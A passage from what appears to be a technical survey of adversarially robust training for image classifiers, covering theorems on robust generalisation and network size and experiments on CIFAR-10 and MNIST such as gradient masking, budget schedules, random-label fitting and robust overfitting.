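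The error on new data depends on the size of the cubes. If one training example has the wrong label, the network is wrong throughout a cube that extends r from the example in every direction and has volume (2r)^d. An attacker can move a new input into this cube from up to r outside it, so the region of vulnerable inputs has volume (4r)^d. With n examples, the robust test error exceeds its minimum by an amount of order n(4r)^d, while the ordinary test error exceeds its minimum by only about n(2r)^d. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for every robust fit of comparable size, so some robust generalisation gap is unavoidable when labels are noisy.

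This gap is negligible if the inputs are spread fairly evenly over the input space. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 values each and a budget of 8/255, n(4r)^d is about 10⁻²⁷⁶⁴. But the bound also contains a factor for how concentrated the inputs are, which is their highest density relative to a uniform spread. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so this factor could be large enough to make the bound useless.

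Two other assumptions are also demanding for images:

- The budget must be below a sixth of the smallest distance between any two training examples, whatever their labels. On CIFAR-10, the closest differently labelled pair is 0.212 apart, so the theorem covers budgets up to 9/255 at most, and fewer if two images with the same label are closer.
- The number of parameters is of order n plus ζ^(−d/α), up to a logarithm. Here ζ measures how far the probability of a label stays from one half, and α is the number of times one can differentiate that probability as a function of the input. With ζ = 0.4 and d = 3,072, the second term is below 50,000 only if α is at least about 260.

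The construction also uses the data distribution, which is unknown. It shows that a network can have both zero robust training error and low robust test error, but gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find such a network rather than another that fits the training data robustly.

### Stopping before the fit

*On achieving optimal adversarial test error*, by Li and Telgarsky, proves that training can find a shallow ReLU network with nearly optimal robust test loss on any data distribution, including one with noisy labels. Training stops early, once the weights have moved a set distance from their starting values, and the attacker must find the worst perturbation at every step. As n grows, the robust test loss of a network with width √n trained for n steps converges to the lowest value any predictor can achieve.

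The bound on the difference between robust training and test loss increases with both the width and the budget, so Li and Telgarsky need a width that grows more slowly than the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, a width of √n is only about 224 units. Without an attacker, the bound does not depend on the width.

The theorem works because the network does not fit noise. Its robust training loss stays close to its robust test loss, so if the lowest possible test loss is well above zero, the training loss is too. A nearly optimal robust loss also does not guarantee a nearly optimal robust error. Suppose the inputs 1 and −1 have the labels 1 and −1, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. The lowest robust loss comes from a constant output of 0. A predictor that outputs 0.001 at 1 and −0.001 at −1 has almost the same loss, but the attacker can make it wrong on every example,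 whereas always predicting 1 is right half the time. Li and Telgarsky show that choosing the best threshold for the output solves this problem.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) support early stopping with a different method in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*. They bound how much the trained network can depend on any single training example. The attack adds a term to their bounds that grows at a rate between r√T and rT, where r is the perturbation budget and T is the number of training steps. Their analysis suggests that robust test accuracy falls with the budget when training is long, though the analysis doesn't require the network to fit the training set.

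### The network size needed for robustness on new data

A network needs no more than about nd parameters to robustly fit n training points in d dimensions. But Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that low robust test error can require exponentially many parameters in d. This holds even if a flat boundary separates the two classes, and however small the perturbation budget is.

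A simple construction shows how this can happen:

1. Take the 2^(d−1) corners of a cube that lies in a flat slice of the input space, and give each corner an arbitrary label.
2. Move each corner a tiny distance off the slice, to one side if its label is 1 and to the other side if it is −1. The slice now separates the classes, so ordinary classification is easy.
3. Let the attacker's budget be slightly larger than that tiny distance. The attacker can then move every input back to its original corner, so a robust classifier has to give each corner its arbitrary label.
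4. A family of networks that can do this for every choice of labels has a VC dimension of at least 2^(d−1).

For d = 3,072, this is about 10⁹²⁴. The VC dimension grows at most roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the network would need about 10⁴⁶² parameters. Points with different labels are still at least one side length of the cube apart, so the robustness ratio can be arbitrarily small.

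The difficulty comes from the labels, which amount to a random table with 2^(d−1) entries. No network, however large, could learn such a table from a training set of realistic size. Photographs presumably follow simpler rules, and the theorem doesn't rule out a small robust network for a particular set of images. Li, Jin and colleagues also consider data that lie on a surface with k dimensions. The required network size is still exponential in the worst case, but in k instead of d.

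They conjecture that robust test accuracy is low in practice because networks have limited expressive power, not because training algorithms are poor. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the test images included, and it was robust on both sets. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a network can memorise those 60,000 images, and the experiment doesn't show that a network of that size can be robust on the whole distribution.

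Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, use the difference in size to explain why a network might do well on unaltered test images but poorly under attack. Let f_clean be a network of moderate size that classifies unaltered inputs well but isn't robust. Now define

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } r \text{ of a training example } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

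This classifier has zero robust training error and keeps the low ordinary test error of f_clean. It also keeps f_clean's high robust test error, because most new inputs lie outside the training balls. A ReLU network can approximate the classifier with about nd more parameters than f_clean, whereas a fully robust network may need exponentially many.

Li and Li infer that adversarial training may lead to networks of this kind because such networks are so much smaller. The size comparison alone doesn't establish that, since gradient descent doesn't search for the smallest network that fits. They therefore analyse training itself in their second theorem, for a two-layer convolutional network on data with one signal patch among noise patches. Over three stages of training, the network partly learns the true feature and then memorises noise patches to fit the training examples robustly. The trained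 network has low ordinary test error but high robust test error.

### A few examples that the network cannot learn

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) found conditions that separate success from failure on patch data. Most training examples, which the paper calls learnable, contain a signal that the network can represent. The rest, which it calls unlearnable, contain a different signal that the network cannot represent. Unlearnable examples have correct labels, but the network can fit them only by memorising their noise patches.

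The theorem for adversarial training has two cases:

- If all the training examples are learnable, the network relies on the signal and its robust test error tends to zero.
- If a few are unlearnable, the network still learns the signal, but it also memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable example. Its robust test error is then at least one half, up to a vanishing term.

**The bound of one half applies to new learnable examples.** The theorem shows that memorising even one example whose signal the network cannot represent can make it vulnerable on inputs whose signal it has learned. This is more surprising than failure on inputs whose signal it cannot represent. In the second case, the number of unlearnable examples is between a constant C and (log d)/C, far smaller than n.

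The attack during training is weaker than the attack at test time. The training attacker may change only the signal patch, along the direction of the signal, while the test attacker may change every value in every patch by up to r. The network therefore never trains against the perturbations of noise patches that cause its errors at test time. Lee and Chung restrict the training attack on purpose, to show that failure occurs even in this idealised setting. Because of this restriction, the theorem doesn't establish zero robust training error against the full attack. The robust training accuracy of 100% comes from their simulations.

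They mainly study adversarial distillation, in which a student network trains on perturbed inputs to match the probabilities given by a teacher network that is already robust. If the teacher is confident about the unlearnable examples, the student memorises noise just as in ordinary adversarial training. If the teacher gives both labels equal probability on those examples, training does little to make the student memorise them, and its robust test error tends to zero. This guarantee holds for a limited number of training steps, but for more steps than a student of the confident teacher takes to memorise noise.

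To look for unlearnable examples in CIFAR-10, they trained 60 models per architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They counted the training images that all 60 models got wrong at their peak robust accuracy. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 (3% of the 50,000 training images) for the much larger WRN-34-10. Whether an image is learnable in this sense therefore depends on the network.

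They then trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. Adversarial training overfitted more as this share rose. A student trained with an uncertain teacher kept its robust test accuracy stable, and its robust training accuracy stayed below 100%. As in Li and Telgarsky's theorem, the network did better on new data when it left some of the training set unfitted. The unlearnable images may also be ambiguous or unusual, so the experiment is stronger evidence that hard examples contribute to overfitting than that they do so through noise memorisation.

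### The number of training examples

*Adversarially robust generalization* can also fail because there are too few training examples, whatever network is used. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proved this for two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions under an ℓ∞ attack of size r. The signal has entries of size about 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). One training example is enough for a low ordinary test error. For a low robust test error, every learning method needs at least on the order of r²√d/log d examples, and averaging on the order of r²√d examples is enough.

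For example, take the averaging classifier of the Gaussian example, with d = 10,000 and a noise standard deviation of 6. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the test errors are about:

| Training examples | Ordinary test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 99.99% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 91% |
| 9 | below 0.001% | 22% |
| 16 | below 0.001% | 0.6% |

With one training example, noise makes up nearly all of the sum of absolute weights that an ℓ∞ attack exploits. Averaging more examples reduces the noise.

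The additional examples don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) divides the expected robust error into ordinary errors and predictions that change under attack. Measuring the second part requires no labels, so unlabelled data can reduce it.

Adversarially trained models often do worse than ordinary ones on unaltered inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for Gaussian and Bernoulli data under ℓ∞ attacks, additional examples can widen this gap before narrowing it.

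The two-layer theorem of Wang, Zhang and Arora has a similar dependence on the budget. Up to logarithms, its bound on ordinary test error becomes small when n is well above d/‖μ‖⁴, and its bound on robust test error becomes small when n is well above d(1 + r)²/‖μ‖⁴. At r = 3, the second quantity is 16 times the first.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The theorems apply to different data, budgets and networks:

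| Setting | Budget | Other main conditions | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, noisy mixture | Small fraction of ‖μ‖ | d above n², few wrong labels | Zero | Near the share of wrong labels |
| The same network and data | ‖μ‖ | The same | Zero | At least 50% |
| Simplified vision transformer | Up to a fraction of ‖μ‖ | Large n·SNR², no wrong labels | Near zero | Near zero |
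| Constructed network | Below a sixth of the smallest distance between examples | Spread-out inputs, smooth label probabilities | Zero | Near the lowest possible |
| Shallow network, early stopping | Any | Width well below n | May stay high | Near the lowest possible, with the best threshold |
| Worst-case separated data | Arbitrarily small | Fewer than exponentially many parameters | Zero with about nd parameters | Bounded away from zero |
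| Patch data, all examples learnable | Between noise and signal size | d above n² | Near zero against the restricted attack | Near zero |
| Patch data, a few unlearnable examples | Between noise and signal size | d above n² | Zero in simulations | At least about 50% |

In the mixture models, the budget must be small compared with the signal, whereas a robust fit only requires it to be small compared with the separation. In the Gaussian example, half the separation was about 14 times the signal size, so a budget large enough to remove the signal completely could still allow a robust fit.

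The sample size determines how much of the signal's strength the network can use. Let q = n‖μ‖²/d, which equals n·SNR² when the noise has standard deviation 1. For the averaging classifier in the Gaussian example, robust test error passes 50% at r/‖μ‖ = √(q/(1 + q)). This limit is 0.30 at q = 0.1, 0.71 at q = 1 and 0.95 at q = 10. The two-layer theorem assumes a small q, so its robust guarantee covers only budgets up to a small fraction of the signal size. The transformer theorem assumes that q is at least a constant, and its guarantee extends to larger budgets.

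One apparent conflict remains. In the two-layer theorem, a constant share of wrong labels does no harm, but in the patch model, a handful of unlearnable examples ruins robust test error. In both cases, the network memorises noise to fit examples that the signal cannot explain. The main difference is whether the attacker can exploit that noise:

- In the mixture model, a noise vector has a length of about √d, while the budget is at most ‖μ‖, which is at most about √(d/n). The attacker can change a new input by only a small fraction of the length of a memorised noise vector.
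- In the patch model, the attacker can change every input value by more than the standard deviation of the noise. That is enough to write most of a memorised noise pattern into a new input.

The patch model's network also cubes the response of each unit, which amplifies any strong match with a memorised pattern.

The exponential lower bound doesn't conflict with the favourable theorems, because it concerns the worst data distribution. The mixture data have a simple robust rule, the sign of ⟨μ, x⟩, which a tiny network can represent. The bound for constructed networks assumes smooth label probabilities, and the number of parameters in those networks is exponential in d unless the smoothness α grows with d.

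None of the training theorems for mixture or patch data applies directly to standard image datasets. The two-layer theorem, the transformer theorem and the theorem on unlearnable examples all require the input dimension d to be at least of order n², where n is the number of training examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with a constant of 1 the theorems cover at most about 55 training examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

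## Experiments on robust training error as the budget grows

The training theorems for mixture and patch data cover only a few dozen images of CIFAR-10's size, so we need experiments to see what adversarial training does with all 50,000. At the usual budget of r = 8/255, it fits nearly all of them. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10 at this budget, without data augmentation or other regularisation. The trained network correctly classified 99.65% of the training images under a 10-step PGD attack, so the attack succeeded on about 175. A stronger attack would probably succeed on more.

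A classifier could robustly fit the training data at perturbation budgets up to 27/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.369 on MNIST, but adversarial training has difficulty at smaller budgets on both datasets.

### Where training from random weights stalls

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at a range of ℓ∞ budgets. The training loss under attack stopped falling once the budget exceeded about 0.35 on MNIST and about 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

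They then tried to get training to work on MNIST at r = 0.4. They changed the random initialization, the optimiser, the learning rate (from 0.1 down to 0.001), the batch size (from 16 to 10,000) and the settings of the PGD attack, and they replaced the small network with a ResNet-18. None of these changes helped. Training did appear to succeed when they replaced PGD with a single-step attack, but only because the network learned to defeat that weak attack.

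The stall at 0.35, which is 95% of the MNIST limit, seems to come more from the training than from the data. Even at 0.4, where the data rule out a perfect fit, the few close pairs force only a few errors, and Shaeiri and colleagues found much better weights at that budget. They took a network already trained at 0.3 and trained it at 0.4 for five more epochs (passes through the training set). The training loss dropped sharply, and 90% of test digits withstood a 200-step PGD attack at 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. Starting from a network trained on unaltered images did not work.

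The same method gave weaker results on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly:

| Training budget | Unaltered images | r = 8/255 | r = 16/255 | r = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Always guessing the same class gives 10% accuracy, so the last network is barely useful at 32/255. It also misclassifies two thirds of unaltered images. These are test results. For the training set, Shaeiri and colleagues plot only the loss, which falls far below its plateau, so we don't know how close these networks came to zero robust training error.

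MNIST tolerates much larger budgets than CIFAR-10 because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, any two different images would be 1 apart in ℓ∞ norm, and rounding each pixel would undo every perturbation below 0.5. Shaeiri and colleagues prove that, for a simple model of random binary images, an attacker with a budget below that does no harm to the best classifier. Real digits have some grey pixels, which is why the limit is 0.369. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues does not do much better than rounding. A robust fit at 0.3 or 0.4 on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about photographs, where most pixels have intermediate values.

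### Training that only appears to succeed

At a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey, no classifier can be robustly correct on more than about 11% of MNIST images, the share of the most common digit. Yet when Shaeiri and colleagues took their network from 0.3 to 0.5, it seemed to have a robust test accuracy of 80%. Stronger attacks found most of the missing errors:

| Attack at r = 0.5 | Robust test accuracy |
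|---|---|
| PGD as used in training | 80% |
| PGD with 1,000 steps of 0.01 | 30% |
| 2,000 steps along the raw gradient, greatly magnified | 14% to 20% |
| Turning every image grey (upper bound for any classifier) | about 11% |

The measured training loss of 0.6 was also too low to be the true robust loss. The robust loss of each image is at least its loss on the grey image. The network gives the grey image only one set of probabilities, so the average loss on it is lowest when these match the shares of the ten digits, and that minimum is about ln 10, or 2.30. When Shaeiri and colleagues trained with a more careful attack of 200 small steps, the loss rose to 1.2 and the robust test accuracy fell to 30%. Even 1.2 is only about half the true minimum, so that attack was still far from finding the worst perturbations.

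This failure is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so it can miss harmful perturbations if the network's gradients don't lead to them. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations the attack finds, and that loss can be low either because the network is robust or because the attack misses the harmful perturbations. A larger budget makes the second case more likely because the attack has a larger region to search.

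Common sanity checks did not expose the problem. The network trained at 0.5 withstood PGD with random restarts, attacks transferred from another network, and 100 million random perturbations per image, each of which moved every pixel up or down by the full budget. Random perturbations were very unlikely to turn a digit grey, because nearly all 784 pixels have to move in the right direction and there are about 10²³⁶ combinations. The network trained at 0.4 passed the same checks, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the network trained at 0.5 passed them too. The two strongest attacks in the table barely reduced the 0.4 network's accuracy, which is better evidence.

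### Why large budgets stall training

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied why training gets harder as the budget grows. They began with linear classifiers and proved that, at a large enough budget, the best weights are all zero, which gives a constant classifier, one with the same output for every input.

For two classes, we can work out the threshold from the closed-form robust loss. Let x̄ be the average of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. The logistic loss is convex, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin:

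$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle+r\|w\|_*}\big)\ \ge\ \log\!\big(1+e^{-\langle w,\bar x\rangle+r\|w\|_*}\big).$$

The inner product ⟨w, x̄⟩ is at most ‖x̄‖·‖w‖\*, with ‖x̄‖ measured in the norm of the budget. So if r ≥ ‖x̄‖, the right-hand side is at least ln 2 for every w. The loss at w = 0 is exactly ln 2, so no other weights give a lower loss.

Smaller budgets already slow training down. At w = 0, the steepest downward slope of the loss is (‖x̄‖ − r)/2, which shrinks as the budget r grows. In the Gaussian example with 100 training examples, ‖x̄‖ was about 11.2, so a budget of 8 reduces the slope by 71%.

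However, a linear classifier collapses only at budgets where no robust linear fit exists. The smallest margin in the training set cannot exceed the average margin, so the maximum margin κ is at most ‖x̄‖. Zero weights are then optimal, and the optimiser correctly finds them. Deep networks, by contrast, can stall at a budget where much better weights exist, as the MNIST result at 0.4 shows.

Liu and colleagues note that their theorem does not extend to deep networks, but they measured similar behaviour in ResNet-18 networks during the first 2,000 updates of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly, and the robust training error took longer to fall.

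In some networks the stall is permanent. An attack cannot change the output of a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input, so adversarial training tends to produce such dead units. If all the units in one layer die, the later layers receive no information about the image, so the network's output is constant. The earlier layers receive no gradient, so training cannot recover. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens in narrow networks trained with large budgets.

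A different problem appears late in training. Both Liu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks, the gradients of the robust loss L_r at two sets of weights θ and θ′ satisfy

$$\|\nabla L_r(\theta)-\nabla L_r(\theta')\|\ \le\ A\,\|\theta-\theta'\|+2rB .$$

A limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights for a fixed image, and B limits how fast it changes with the image. Without an attacker, r is zero, so a small step in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. With an attacker, even an arbitrarily small step can make the worst perturbation jump from one side of the ball to the other, a distance of 2r. The convergence proofs had to handle the same jumps.

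The inequality only gives an upper bound on the change in the gradient, but the measurements agree with it. In the last 2,000 updates, gradients were larger at larger budgets, so the weights had not settled. The minima were also sharper, meaning the loss rose more steeply when the weights moved in the most sensitive directions. Small changes to the weights in those directions also led PGD to quite different perturbations.

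I would be wrong to blame sharp minima alone for high training error, though.

The CIFAR-10 measurements stop at a budget of 8/255, where large networks still fit nearly every training image. The slow start better explains the failures at larger budgets.

### Raising the budget gradually

If the trouble lies near the starting weights, starting with a small budget and raising it during training should help. Shaeiri and colleagues raised the budget r by 0.01 per epoch on MNIST. At r = 0.4, the network reached 91% robust test accuracy, about the same as the network whose budget went from 0.3 to 0.4 in one jump. On CIFAR-10 they tried several linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

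Liu and colleagues tested two schedules on MNIST with a target of 0.4. The linear schedule reaches the target halfway through the 100 epochs, while the cosine schedule starts more slowly and gets there after about 61 epochs. They compared both with a constant budget of 0.4 and measured robust test error with three attacks:

| Budget during training | PGD as in training | AutoPGD, 100 steps | Square attack |
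|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.6% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| Cosine schedule | 6.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Linear schedule | 6.7% | 13.9% | 17.1% |

AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the Square attack searches at random using only the network's outputs. A random search should not beat an attack that uses the gradients, so the last column is a sign of some gradient masking at 0.4. The 90% accuracy that Shaeiri and colleagues measured with PGD at this budget may therefore be too high, although their networks were different.

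The first row also shows that training at 0.4 is possible from random starting weights, which Shaeiri and colleagues thought was infeasible. Liu and colleagues managed it with a constant budget. Both groups used the Adam optimiser, but Liu and colleagues set its learning rate to 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest rate in the earlier experiments. They also trained for longer and with smaller attack steps, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation. It clearly matters, though, because training with a constant budget sometimes failed at rates of 0.0003 or 0.001, even when they raised the rate gradually from zero. Budget schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates.

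At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, schedules make little difference to robust test error. The linear schedule reduced robust test error under PGD from 55.0% to 53.5% for a ResNet-18 and from 56.2% to 56.1% for a VGG network (an older convolutional design). The VGG network's error on unaltered images fell more, from 28.3% to 23.6%.

The budget can also vary between images. In *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) give a budget above 8/255 to images that the network classifies confidently, and in one version they give a smaller one to misclassified images. They report better robustness against new attacks, but the network no longer has to fit a ball of the same size around every image.

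### The effect of network size

Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, doubling the size each time. The smallest networks could learn from unaltered images but learned nothing useful when trained against PGD. The researchers concluded that capacity is crucial for robustness. This is consistent with the proofs that robust fitting can require a larger network, but a small network can also fail because training gets stuck.

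Liu and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by changing the schedule while keeping the network the same. Their standard MNIST network has 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers and 1,024 hidden units. They shrank it to as few as 4 and 8 filters and 128 hidden units. At a constant budget of 0.4, the smallest networks failed to train. With a linear or cosine schedule, they trained successfully and had competitive robust test error. So these networks were large enough to do much better, but the constant budget kept training from finding the right weights.

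*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) found something similar on MNIST with a modified form of adversarial training. The smallest of its networks had one filter in the first layer, two in the second and 32 hidden units. Only this network collapsed, and only in the setting that left misclassified images unperturbed.

Making the network larger doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Shaeiri and colleagues tried a ResNet-18 on MNIST, and it stalled at 0.4 just as their small network did. Width makes dead layers less likely, but it doesn't remove the weak gradients near the starting weights.

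### Fitting random labels

Random labels are a harder test of memorisation, because the network cannot use any pattern that the images share. Dong and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained the same WRN-28-10 with two methods. One was standard adversarial training with PGD. The other was TRADES, which minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

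The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises predictions that change under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant β, here 6, sets the balance between the two terms.

With true labels and a perturbation budget of 8/255, TRADES and standard adversarial training both reached almost 100% robust training accuracy. With random labels, TRADES still reached 99.55%, but standard adversarial training could fit the labels at a budget of 1/255 and not at 2/255 or above. Larger networks, other optimisers, other learning rates and a single-step attack made no difference.

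By elimination, this failure comes from the training method. The data cannot be the cause, since the limit was still about 16/255 when Yang and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels. Network size cannot be the cause either, since TRADES fitted the same network to the same kind of labels at 8/255.

Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to early training. With TRADES, the gradient of the ordinary loss is initially much larger than that of the KL term, so the network first memorises the unaltered images and only later extends each label to the ball around its image. Standard adversarial training has to do both at once, with gradients that change abruptly from step to step. To test this explanation, they trained on a mixture of the ordinary and robust losses and gradually shifted all the weight to the robust loss, which made training on random labels succeed. Like a budget schedule,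 this method starts with an easier problem and ends with the original one.

Regularisation affected the two kinds of labels very differently. These are the robust training accuracies with TRADES at 8/255:

| Regularisation | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 99.55% |
| Weight decay | 99.53% | 99.53% |
| Dropout | 99.40% | 92.23% |
| Weight decay and dropout | 99.20% | 81.57% |
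| Data augmentation | 97.03% | 86.10% |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 97.28% | 69.62% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not significantly affect memorisation. This is true of unaltered images, on which all these networks had training accuracy above 99%, but accuracy under attack fell a lot, from 99.55% to 69.62%. Data augmentation adds shifted and mirrored copies of each image, so the network has many more balls to memorise, and random labels have no pattern that would make this easier.

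The methods differed in the same way on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), on SVHN, with other network designs and with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. On SVHN, TRADES did not quite reach 100% with random labels. The data may be partly responsible, because 8/255 is already two thirds of the limit with true labels, and random labeling gives different labels to similar pictures of the same digit.

A fit to random labels is useless on new images. Without regularisation, the two TRADES networks differ by only 0.1 percentage points in robust training accuracy, but their robust test accuracies are 37.47% and 0.15%. **Robust training error near zero therefore cannot, by itself, distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has only memorised.**

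At 16/255, TRADES still converged on random labels, although that budget is right at the limit for shuffled labels. At 32/255, neither method came near 100% robust training accuracy, even with true labels. Dong and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable gradients.

### Three causes of a high training error

Robust training error can be high because no classifier can fit the data at that budget, because the network is too small, or because the optimiser has failed. The first cause is the easiest to check, since the conflict graph gives the lowest possible error before any training. On MNIST with a budget of 0.5, that minimum is about 89%, so any lower measurement means the attack is faulty.

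If one training method reaches low robust training error under a reliable attack, the network is large enough to fit the data at that budget, and any method that does worse with the same network has an optimisation problem. Standard adversarial training on random labels is the clearest example. The narrow MNIST networks at 0.4 are another, though a less certain one because PGD misses some errors at that budget.

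It is much harder to show that a network is too small than to show that it is large enough. A hundred failed training runs don't prove that no suitable weights exist, and the lower bounds on network size apply to worst-case data. The early capacity experiments are consistent with a size limit but don't establish one, because small networks later succeeded when trained with schedules.

The robust training error on CIFAR-10 at 32/255 remains unexplained. This budget is 1.18 times the limit for a perfect fit, so some error is unavoidable and unstable gradients cannot be the only obstacle. But two images with different labels conflict at this budget only if they are within 0.251 of each other, and the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479. The unavoidable error is therefore probably small, and most of the shortfall must come from the optimiser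 or the network. Counting the conflicts would give the exact minimum error. Training the same network with TRADES and a gradually rising budget would then test how much of the remaining error is due to optimisation.

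## Experiments on the gap between robust training and robust test error

A network that fits the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly under adversarial perturbation can be much less robust on new images. Dong and colleagues trained an unregularised TRADES network on the true labels, and its robust generalisation gap (robust test error minus robust training error) was about 62 percentage points.

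### Robust overfitting

Part of the gap appears late in training. Rice and colleagues trained networks adversarially on four datasets and tracked robust test error throughout. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. For ℓ∞ budgets, they used a PGD attack with 10 steps of size 2/255.

For a wide residual network at 8/255, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut. It then rose for the rest of training and ended at 51.4%, while the robust training loss kept falling. This pattern, called robust overfitting, appeared on every dataset. The final values in the table are averages over the last five epochs.

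| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise in points | Ordinary test error, at the lowest point → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% → 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% → 11.0% |
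| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% → 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% → 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% → 63.2% |

The ImageNet figures are less certain than the others. Rice and colleagues started training from published networks instead of random weights, and the final robust error at 4/255 fluctuated with a standard deviation of 9 points. The paper also gives three different values for the ℓ2 budget on ImageNet (76/255, 128/255 and 3), so the table leaves it out.

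Rice and colleagues plot the robust training error but give no figures for it, so the exact gap at each point is unknown. They report that, for every network width they tried on CIFAR-10, robust training error was lower at the end of training than when robust test error was lowest. For the wide residual network, robust test error rose by 8.2 points between those two points, so the gap grew by more than that.

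Subtracting ordinary test error from robust test error gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this share rose from 29.3% to 38.0% while ordinary test error fell slightly, so someone who monitored only ordinary test error would have missed the problem. On ImageNet, ordinary test error rose too, and at 4/255 this accounts for more than half of the rise in robust test error.

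Robust overfitting occurs with several training methods. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to it, and their lowest robust test errors were higher than with abrupt cuts. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at a tenth of the CIFAR-10 value, overfitting began before the first cut. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust test error rose from 45.0% to 50.6% with TRADES, and from 53.7% to 59.8% when a single-step attack replaced PGD during training.

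### Early stopping and other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the network from the point in training where it does best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose. For a ResNet-18, the network they selected had a robust test error of 46.9%, while the lowest robust test error at any point in training was 46.7%. The lowest errors in the table above come from choosing the stopping point with the test set itself, which gives an unfair advantage, but this result suggests the advantage is small.

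Early stopping made ordinary adversarial training with PGD competitive with more elaborate methods such as TRADES. A TRADES network taken from an early point in training had a published robust test error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early and got 42.3% with the same architecture and attack. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the improvements that newer algorithms had claimed by 2020.

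They also tried standard remedies for overfitting on the same ResNet-18, with the best setting they found for each:

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error of the final network |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute weights (ℓ1) | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared weights (ℓ2) | 46.4% | 55.2% or 51.4% |
| Cutout (hiding a square patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
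| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |

The paper gives two different final figures for the ℓ2 penalty, but with either one, none of these remedies matched early stopping by the end of training. Combining them with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points. Only additional unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping.

The strongest weight penalties kept robust training and test error equal throughout training, but they did this by preventing the network from fitting the training images. The final robust test error was worse, so a small gap is not a good goal in itself.

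### Larger networks and longer training

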